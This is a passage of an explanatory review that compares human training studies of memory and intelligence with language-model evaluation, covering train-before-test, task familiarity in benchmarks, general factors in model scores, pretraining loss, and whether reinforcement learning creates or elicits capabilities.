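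The older adults might have needed more time. To test this, Baltes and Kliegl (1992), in *Further Testing of Limits of Cognitive Plasticity*, brought back 35 of the 37 participants and extended the programme to 38 sessions over sixteen months. By the end, each person had tried to form 4,380 images. The new lessons also adjusted the pace for each learner, speeding up after a good score and slowing down after two poor ones.

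After two sessions of instruction, the young adults recalled an average of 23.6 words at the two slowest speeds, and the older adults recalled 13.3. Further practice improved both groups but did not close the gap. At the end of the programme, the older adults averaged 14.3 words across five speeds, fewer than the 17.0 the young adults had averaged soon after their first instruction, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Only one person in each group scored within the other group's range, and no older adult reached the young adults' average. The older adults were an able sample, with an average IQ of 125 against 118 for the young adults.

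Baltes and Kliegl also checked whether tests taken before the training, including measures of word recall, mental speed and visual imagery, could have predicted the final scores. Early in the programme, age did not significantly improve predictions based on such tests, but by the last sessions it explained a further 11% of the variance. A tester who had seen only the first scores would have missed much of the difference between the two groups.

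### Baltes's three levels

Baltes (1987) set out the theory behind these experiments in *Theoretical Propositions of Life-Span Developmental Psychology*. It distinguishes three levels of performance:

- Baseline performance is what a person does on a task without help or special treatment.
- Baseline reserve capacity is the most a person can do at that moment, using every resource already available. Testers measure it under conditions that bring out maximum performance.
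- Developmental reserve capacity is what a person can do after training or development has raised that maximum.

The boundary between the second and third levels is not sharp. *Comparing Memory Skill Maintenance Across the Life Span* (Brehmer, Li and colleagues, 2008) places performance with newly taught strategies or cues at the second level and performance after extensive practice with them at the third. In Baltes's wording, teaching a strategy could already belong to the third level. A researcher who reports a reserve capacity therefore has to state exactly what help the person received. Baltes also held that nobody can measure the ultimate maximum, because a new training method may always produce a higher score.

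Conclusions about groups depend on which level the researcher compares. Baltes describes studies in which people aged 60 to 80 practised problems from intelligence tests and then scored about as well as many younger adults who had received no training. This is good evidence that older people can improve, but it compares a trained group with an untrained one. When younger and older adults both learned the method of loci, the younger adults moved further ahead. Baltes and Lindenberger (1988) reviewed fifteen years of this research and likewise found that training could reverse much of the age-related loss in ordinary performance, but less of the loss near the limits of capacity.

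Equal training can also change how groups rank. In an earlier study that Brehmer and colleagues summarise, 108 people aged 9 to 78 learned a version of the method of loci. The older adults gained less from practice than the children, who overtook them by the end. The training still worked for the older adults, since every age group improved by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

### What equal training leaves open

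Equal training removes differences in practice during the experiment, but not those from earlier life. The young and old people in Berlin had different schooling, jobs and health care, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to age groups. Baltes and Kliegl thought these generational differences were unlikely to explain such a large gap, but conceded that only studies following several generations over time could settle the question.

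In *Professional Expertise Does Not Eliminate Age Differences in Imagery-Based Memory Performance*, Lindenberger, Kliegl and Baltes (1992) tested one version of the objection, that older adults do worse because they lack practice in forming mental images. Older people who had done this for a living should not have that disadvantage. The researchers recruited six older graphic designers, most of them still working, along with six other older adults, six young design students and six other students. The older designers outperformed the other older adults after training, but every young participant, including those with no background in design, did better than every older one.

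With six people in each group, the experiment was too small to estimate precisely how much the designers' background helped. It also could not separate their experience from their talent, since people who form vivid images may be more likely to become designers. But it makes lack of practice a much less plausible explanation for the whole gap. Baltes and Kliegl attributed the gap to limits in the ageing brain, while noting that a lifetime of experience also shapes the brain. The design isolates a difference in how much people gain from the same lessons, and that difference may have both inherited and acquired causes.

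The method also assumes that the same lessons prepare everyone equally well and that the test can measure the full gain. Brehmer and colleagues could not interpret the young adults' scores from just after instruction, because so many were close to the maximum. A test that is too easy after training makes the best learners look closer to the rest than they are. Evaluators make the same two assumptions when they use train-before-test to compare AI models.

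A measured maximum can also become outdated. Brehmer and colleagues retested 100 of the 108 participants eleven months after the lessons ended. The adults performed about as well as before, but the children beat their earlier best, presumably because their brains had continued to mature and they could use the technique more effectively.

### Do higher test scores mean more intelligence?

People usually score higher the second time they take an intelligence test, and coaching can raise their scores further. In *Reserve capacity of the elderly in aging-sensitive tests of fluid intelligence*, a study of 204 healthy older adults, those who received ten training sessions improved substantially on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. To find out what such people had learned, Baltes, Kliegl and Dittmann-Kohli compared scores with and without time pressure, results on easy and difficult items,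 and the numbers of right and wrong answers. They concluded in *On the locus of training gains in research on the plasticity of fluid intelligence in old age* that much of the improvement could come from activating and practising skills that the participants already had.

A statistical approach to the same question uses the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, g. A subtest's g loading is its correlation with that factor, so a subtest with a loading of 0.8 reflects g more strongly than one with a loading of 0.4. The researcher works out the gain on each subtest in standard deviations:

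gain = (average score after − average score before) / standard deviation before

The next step is to correlate the gains with the loadings. If a rise in g alone caused the gains, the subtests with the highest loadings should show the largest gains. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues applied this method to retesting and coaching in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007). They found a negative correlation and concluded that the gains were not gains in g. On this view, retaking a test makes people more familiar with its tasks but not more intelligent.

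The conclusion is plausible for simple retesting, because a few weeks between two sittings leave little time for general ability to change. But the method can miss a real rise in g, because the correlation depends on which subtests gained most, not on how much they gained overall. For example, if coaching raised everyone's g by half a standard deviation and also taught tricks for particular subtests, the correlation might not reveal the rise in g.

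| g loading of subtest | Gain through g | Gain from tricks | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A gain in g accounts for 1.50 of the 2.75 standard deviations gained across the five subtests, although the correlation of −0.99 between the loadings and the total gains seems to rule one out. Critics of the method prefer to fit a single statistical model to the scores from both sittings and estimate the change in g directly. That model needs at least one subtest that coaching affected only through g, as in the top row of the table, and researchers have to justify their choice of subtest on other grounds.

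The loadings are also hard to interpret. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, combined 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants. The subtests that depended most on culture, such as vocabulary, tended to share more variance with general intelligence, and among adults they were also more heritable. Few people learn many new words between two sittings of a test, but almost anyone can get faster at an unfamiliar puzzle. A negative correlation between loadings and gains may therefore arise partly because knowledge takes longer to acquire than skill at puzzles.

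A more direct check is to give coached people an unrelated test they did not practise. If coaching improved their general ability, they should do better on that test too.

### How the role of ability changes with practice

Ability may matter more at one stage of learning than at another. Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, studied this by giving people ability tests, having them all practise the same task, and correlating their test scores with their performance at successive points. Because everyone got the same amount of practice, differences in practice time cannot produce the correlations.

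Ackerman's theory divides skill learning into three phases. In the first, the learner has to understand the task and try out ways of doing it, so performance depends most on general intelligence. In the second, the learner combines the steps into a faster routine, and performance depends more on perceptual speed, the ability to compare and process simple symbols quickly. In the third, the routine is automatic, and the remaining differences in performance come mainly from psychomotor ability, such as how fast a person can move an arm or press a key.

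Ackerman's reanalysis of three older experiments on simple motor tasks fits the later part of this sequence. As people practised, their performance correlated less with perceptual speed and more with speed of arm movement. Their rankings also changed, so early rankings predicted final ones poorly. Scores correlated most strongly between neighbouring trials and least between the first and last.

The sequence depends on whether the task is consistent. In a consistent task, the same signal always calls for the same response, so the learner can make the response automatic. In a varied task, the right response keeps changing, so the learner has to think each time. Ackerman found that even after practice, general ability stayed more closely related to performance in varied tasks than in consistent ones, and people could get faster on average without becoming more alike in performance.

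In 24 experiments, practice reduced the spread of people's response times by an average of 34%. The experiments involved 9 to 200 minutes of practice, far less than the thousands of hours that concert musicians practice, so they mostly cover early learning.

Whether practice makes people more alike can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose one person solves 10 problems a minute and another solves 20, and practice doubles both rates. The gap grows from 10 problems a minute to 20. In seconds per problem, the same two people go from 6 and 3 to 3 and 1.5, so the gap shrinks from 3 seconds to 1.5. Ackerman reasonably chose response time because modern theories of skill use it, but the 34% figure would not apply to other units.

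This objection applies less to the age studies. Changing the unit could make the gap between the average scores of young and old look larger or smaller, but it would not change the order of the individual scores, so nearly all the young adults would still score higher than nearly all the older ones.

Ackerman limited the theory to skills that involve movement, such as driving or operating simple machinery, and excluded chess and physics problems. Complex tasks can show a different pattern. In *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition*, people learned a complex task alone or in pairs, and in both groups the link between cognitive ability and performance grew stronger over the training sessions. The study's explanation extends Ackerman's theory by adding that learners can return to earlier phases as they work on new parts of the task.

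The distinction between consistent and varied tasks may also explain why practice narrowed the gaps between people in many of Ackerman's experiments but widened them in the Berlin memory studies. In the method of loci, the landmarks stay the same, so people can learn the route until it is automatic, but the words change each time and the learner has to invent a new image for every one. Baltes and Kliegl suspected that the older adults fell behind in imagining these new connections between words and places.

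## What happens when every model gets the same preparation before a test?

Two models can score differently on a test because only one was trained for that kind of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) removed this difference by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing scores. Newer models had scored well above older ones, but almost all of that lead disappeared after the fine-tuning.

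This problem is called training on the test task. It differs from training on the test itself, in which the actual questions get into the training data. Researchers agree that should never happen, but training on the test task is legitimate and often deliberate. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining text partly by checking which mixes raised benchmark scores. So even a base model may already be well prepared for a particular test.

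Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose letting every model train for the test before comparing the models, because nobody can reliably find out what a model saw in training. They liken training for a test to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

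### The lead of newer models

The experiment covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, another word for weights. One test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge, and the other was GSM8K, school maths problems that take several steps. Some of these models cost far more to pretrain than others, so a fair comparison has to allow for computation. A standard estimate is

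C ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Llama 2 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters but trained on only 2 trillion tokens, so its training took a similar number of operations, about 8 × 10²³. The two models perform about equally well.

The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

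accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the score from guessing. Models with log C below c only guess, and above that point accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. In late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining. Moving the cutoff by two months either way made little difference.

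Newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models improved a great deal, some from scores no better than guessing, while newer ones gained little.

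The fine-tuning might have happened to suit older models better. The standard settings did make several newer models worse, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers had to fine-tune those with a smaller step size. As a check, they used the best of five step sizes for each newer model and left the older models on their original settings. The two groups still differed by only half a point on MMLU.

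The researchers also tested whether equal preparation could remove a lead they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had beaten them by. After the originals and copies received the same further fine-tuning, the difference was 0.6 points on each test.

On five harder tests, the models that had already had these lessons gave a more mixed result.

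| Test | Lead of newer models, in points | Difference after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard maths) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The differences on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant, possibly because the practice material fitted these tests badly. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, equal fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

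The maths result is also less precise than the half-point difference suggests. In a second analysis, which stated its causal assumptions, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from training on the task. The estimate for GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real advantage of five or six points would still fit the data. The MMLU estimate was more precise, with a standard error of 0.9.

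### Knowledge or format?

When Chase and Ericsson switched S.F. from digits to letters, his span dropped, which showed what he had learned. Changing a test's format can also show what a model has learned. In MMLU's usual format, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester takes whichever of the four answers the model rates as the most probable continuation.

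Newer models had no significant lead on two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), when the questions were in cloze format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze reduced their lead from about 7 points to 0.8. Newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

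This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning alone, because it involves no extra training that could have taught the older models anything. There is no equivalent check for GSM8K. Some of the 600,000 practice problems may have taught the older models mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models were ahead partly because they were better at mathematics, and the fine-tuning helped the older models catch up.

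Practice with one format can also help on many tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, studied the narrower trick of training on a benchmark's own datasets. They calculated that a typical model would need to train on 13 of the 24 tasks in one suite to top a ranking by average score, assuming that training on one task doesn't change the scores on the others. The ARC and HellaSwag results suggest that a developer may need to train on far fewer tasks, since fine-tuning on MMLU-style questions was enough to nearly equalise the models' scores on both.

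Task familiarity also affects when an ability seems to appear. Models trained with little computation often score no better than guessing, but scores climb steeply once training computation passes some level, a pattern known as emergence. Among older models, MMLU scores began to climb at about 10²² operations. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to climb at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twentieth as much. Many models that had scored no better than guessing could beat chance once they had learned how to answer the questions.

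### Do different tests rank models alike?

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same idea to 24 tests, ranging from grammar and common sense to medicine, and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For every combination of model and test, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on up to 50,000 of that test's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They wanted to know whether a model's score on one test would better predict its scores on the others after equal preparation.

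They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both tests put the same one ahead. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Under direct evaluation the average τ was 0.52, so two tests ordered about 76% of the pairs of models the same way. With train-before-test the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of the pairs, which halved the disagreements. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. For the biggest outlier, a test of factual questions called NQ-Open, the average τ with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

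After equal preparation, the scores also looked more like measurements of a single quantity. The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among models. It accounted for 70% of the variance under direct evaluation and 86% after equal preparation. Within the Qwen family alone, the figure rose from 74% to 93%. Models pretrained with more computation scored higher on this component.

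Much of this agreement comes from comparing small models with large ones, as a breakdown by size makes clear.

| Parameters, in billions | τ, direct evaluation | τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal preparation helped in every group, but among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two tests still ranked about 36% of the pairs in opposite orders, where chance would give 50%. This is another case of restriction of range, the effect that weakens correlations among elite athletes. When models are similar in size, the main difference between them is gone, and the remaining differences are small or specific to one kind of task. For choosing between a small model and a large one, these results add little to what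 size already predicts. Evaluators of frontier models often compare close rivals, and they can't rely on one test to settle the order, even after equal preparation.

The tests were also fairly alike. In 22 of the 24, the model only had to give the right short answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The researchers dropped five other tests because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve on them after fine-tuning, so the results apply to tests on which this kind of preparation works. Longer answers may follow a different pattern. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' scores on tests such as MMLU correlate only weakly with how well those models handle open-ended tasks after post-training.

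### Preparation with almost no answer key

Many tests come without training examples, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared each model on the test questions while withholding the answers to all but one.

In the first stage, the model practises a single question with a known answer, and reinforcement learning rewards correct responses. This mostly teaches it what an answer should look like. In the second stage, it attempts each test question 32 times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. If 20 of the 32 attempts end in 42, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to answer 42, whether or not 42 is right. The method therefore works only when the model's most common answer is usually correct.

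The first stage can be essential. On a test of diagnosis from patient records, one model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Its responses almost always agreed in the vote, so the reward was high, but accuracy was only 25%.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and models that other groups had fine-tuned from it. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. After Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models still kept a consistent lead, so the procedure does not simply make all models equal. Their developers had trained them on responses written by a much stronger model, a method called distillation.

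The 27-point figure is somewhat uncertain because the scores before preparation came from other groups' papers, while those after it came from Wang and Heckel's own runs. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, preparation raised the base version's score on the MATH500 set of maths problems from 0.6% to 40.5%. The fine-tuned version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, either because the preparation harmed it or because the two testing setups differed. That drop has little effect on this comparison, since nearly all of the narrowing came from the base version's rise, but the same mismatch could affect other pairs. Wang and Heckel also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

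Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, might seem unfair because a model could memorise answers to those questions. Wang and Heckel prepared several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the models had not merely memorised answers to particular questions. They could still have improved at this kind of problem in general, because both halves contain the same kind.

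### Does the preparation itself teach the skill?

An obvious objection to all three studies is that the preparation is itself training. If it teaches models the skill being tested, their final scores reflect both that training and the ability they had before it.

Some evidence suggests that preparation mostly brings out what pretraining had already provided. On the diagnosis test, Wang and Heckel's method raised the small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and the medical model MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. The method gave the models the correct diagnosis only for the one worked case, so it could hardly have taught them much medicine. Whether reinforcement learning can also add capability is a separate dispute. Among the base models that Zhang and colleagues tested, pretraining loss, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted the ranking afterwards quite well,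 so the preparation can't have created that order.

Neither result shows that every kind of preparation is so harmless. Preparation can range from a single example to 600,000 solved maths problems, and the amount can change which model scores higher. *No Second Run* (2026) measures what it calls learning aptitude, the number of points a base model gains for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. Suppose that after 1,000 examples model A scores 40% and model B scores 35%, and that A gains 5 points per tenfold increase while B gains 10. At 10,000 examples both score 45%, and at 100,000 B leads by 55% to 50%. Which model has the greater potential therefore depends on the amount of training, just as Baltes's reserve capacities depend on how much help a person receives.

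The choice of training data matters too. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. With their method, which uses a single worked example, accuracy varied by less than one point when they changed the example. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because swapping an entire collection is a bigger change than swapping one example. But it shows that a potential of, say, 70% means little unless the evaluator also names the training data.

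It is less clear what the 16 points mean for comparisons between models. The ranking stays the same if a poor collection of training data lowers every model's score by a similar amount, but it can change if a collection suits some models better than others. An experiment with a single model can't show which of these happens. Until someone tests several models with several collections, an evaluator would do well to repeat the comparison with at least two collections and trust only the differences that appear with every one.

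So the objection weakens the case for potential as an absolute measure of what pretraining provided more than it weakens the claim that task familiarity had distorted the earlier comparisons. For MMLU, the change of format supports that claim without any training.

### A general factor in existing scores

Researchers can also look for base capability by analysing existing scores. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do, so researchers have looked for a general factor in their scores like g in human intelligence research. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying measures and used these to predict performance on other tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance among 591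 models on 12 tests.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, extended the approach to frontier models, including closed ones. They compiled a table of published scores for 84 models on 133 tests, with fewer than a quarter of the cells filled. Two numbers per model were enough to describe most of the table. They could predict a model's other published scores from its results on five well-chosen tests, with a median error of 3.9 points.

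They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in the parts of the table with no gaps. This is less convincing than the successful predictions of hidden scores, because the complete parts are small. One covers 42 models but only 4 tests, and another covers 13 tests but only 6 models. Two factors will explain a large share of the differences among six models almost regardless of what the tests measure.

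The first factor runs from small, old models to the strongest recent ones, and all 133 tests contribute to it in the same direction. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition maths and web search at the other. Task familiarity may explain part of secondary factors like this one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the second component shrank from 13% of the variance to 7% after every model got the same preparation.

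The first factor includes anything that raises scores across the board, such as broad post-training or letting a model reason for longer. About four in five of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected came from the model's own developer, who chose the settings. The factor therefore summarises how good the finished products are. It can help identify a score that is oddly high for a given model, which might be a sign of special preparation, but it can't be used to measure how much of a model's general strength came from pretraining.

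### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure, because developers can take it before any post-training. It is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and pretraining aims to reduce it. Researchers often convert it to bits per byte to compare models that divide text into different tokens. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale, and lower values are better for all three.

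Zhang and colleagues measured the loss on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Base models that predicted this text better before fine-tuning generally ranked higher on the 24 tests after it, with an average τ of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training to follow requests. Such training tends to raise test scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the loss no longer reflects pretraining alone.

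Technical errors can also distort the measure. The testing software split long articles into pieces without adding the start marker that Gemma models need. As a result, Gemma 7B measured 4.8 bits per byte on Wikipedia, compared with 1.1 for a model with about a twentieth as many parameters, so Zhang and colleagues excluded all Gemma models.

The figure of 0.78 again depends on comparing models of very different sizes. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 versions of a model with one billion parameters by varying the training objective and the data. When they compared every pair, the version with the lower loss did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of cases, depending on the task, which is worse than chance. A τ of 0.78 corresponds to ranking 89% of pairs correctly.

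Part of the explanation is probably that some models had been trained on the task that loss measures. Some of the 50 versions were trained to predict the next token, and others to fill in missing passages. The usual loss favours the first group, but models from the second did well after fine-tuning. Predictions based on how well each model filled gaps were right in 61% to 70% of cases. Pretraining loss is therefore most useful for comparing models that have the same training objective but differ greatly in computation, or for following one developer's models over time.

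### Closed models and tests without training data

Train-before-test can be applied without the base model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and equal fine-tuning reduced the lead of the newer ones from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. But the method requires some way to change the weights, which the developers of many closed models, including GPT-6.2, do not offer. Zhang and colleagues blame the provider in such cases. That may be fair, but outside evaluators still have to use weaker methods.

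Evaluators can put worked examples in the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five examples per question raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Evaluators can also ask the same questions in several formats. *No Second Run* recommends taking a base model's best score across several testing methods, because any single method may miss some of the model's abilities. However, the best of many noisy scores will be too high by chance, so evaluators should fix the list of formats in advance and confirm the highest-scoring one on fresh questions. The developer doesn't have these limits and could run the full procedure on its own model, or publish its pretraining loss on an agreed text.

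For a test without training data, evaluators can borrow examples from similar tests, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for MMLU. The examples have to match the task closely, though, as the ten-option questions in MMLU Pro showed. Wang and Heckel's method needs only one labelled example, and in their trial it took about 7 times as much computation as direct evaluation, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. But it also needs access to the weights, and it relies on counting identical answers, which works poorly for code because two correct programs rarely look the same. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried the method on tasks in which a model takes many steps and gathers information along the way.

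Zhang and colleagues recommend that makers of future benchmarks publish training examples along with the test. This would make it easier for developers to prepare their models, but evaluators can cancel much of that advantage by giving every model the same examples.

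## Does fine-tuning create capabilities or bring out existing ones?

Giving every model the same preparation removes many differences in score, but it does not show whether the preparation taught the models anything. Li and Liu frame the question in terms of a model's accessible support, which is what it can produce within a finite budget. In their terms, training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour already within that support more frequent, and creates one if it adds a behaviour that was outside it.

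### The reweighting formula

If reinforcement learning found the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the base model, the tuned model would give each response the probability

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, p₀ is the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Here exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. So training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

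Suppose the base model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, and a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, initially 1 to 999, by exp(10), or about 22,000. The model then answers correctly about 96% of the time. With β at 0.2, it answers correctly 13% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only exp(2), or 7.4, and the model is still correct less than 1% of the time. A moderate change in β can therefore make it look as if the model has suddenly gained a new skill.

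If an untuned model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts (pass@1000) is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An evaluator who allows 1,000 attempts would say that fine-tuning brought out an existing skill. With only 10 attempts, the untuned model's chance is about 1%, and the same fine-tuning would seem to have created the skill.

The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may never reach. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes. If each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is only 1.6%. Some trainers also drop the penalty, in which case the formula sets no limit and the main obstacle is finding a correct response to reward. Li and Liu argue that training creates a capability when something helps the model find one,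 such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or new information.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if we treat a response as highly rewarded when it is much more common in the demonstrations than in the base model's output. So we can't tell from the type of training alone whether fine-tuning created a capability or brought out an existing one. A model may learn something new from a stronger model's demonstrations, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only make existing behaviour more reliable.

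### Base models with many attempts

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, using the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The starting models for mathematics were true base models, but those for the other two areas had already had some post-training.

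In one clear example of this pattern, Yue and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After fine-tuning, the model's first-attempt score nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

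By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. This fits the finding that distilled models kept their lead after equal preparation, and it supports Li and Liu's view that the source of training data matters more than the type of training.

Later work also found that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing skill, at least on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school maths problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after training. When the base model sampled 64 answers to each, it solved all 29. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the models' internals and concluded that training changed which answers they gave, not how they represented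 errors in arithmetic.

### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because flawed reasoning may still lead to the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if its answer and its reasoning are both correct.

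One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a third model check every solution several times. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

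The objection holds for AIME but does not overturn the general pattern. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. For AIME 2024, they found at least one for five of the six clear cases. The base model also caught up in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Wen and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and their automatic judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution.

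### Longer training

Another objection is that the early experiments stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a set of problems. ProRL, a recipe from researchers at Nvidia, trains a small model for thousands of steps on varied tasks. It also periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with the current, partly trained one. Under the formula, the gains from each round then multiply. With β at 0.5, five full rounds would each multiply the odds by exp(2), or exp(10) in all, raising the probability of the answer in the earlier example from 0.1% to 96%.

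Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested in *The Invisible Leash?* whether ProRL extends what a model can solve. They compared a distilled model with the second ProRL model trained from it, giving each up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved.

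Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's success rate on a question is one in n, it solves that question at least once in about 63% of runs of n attempts, so two runs of the same model would give different results nearly half the time. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of 175 to 48.

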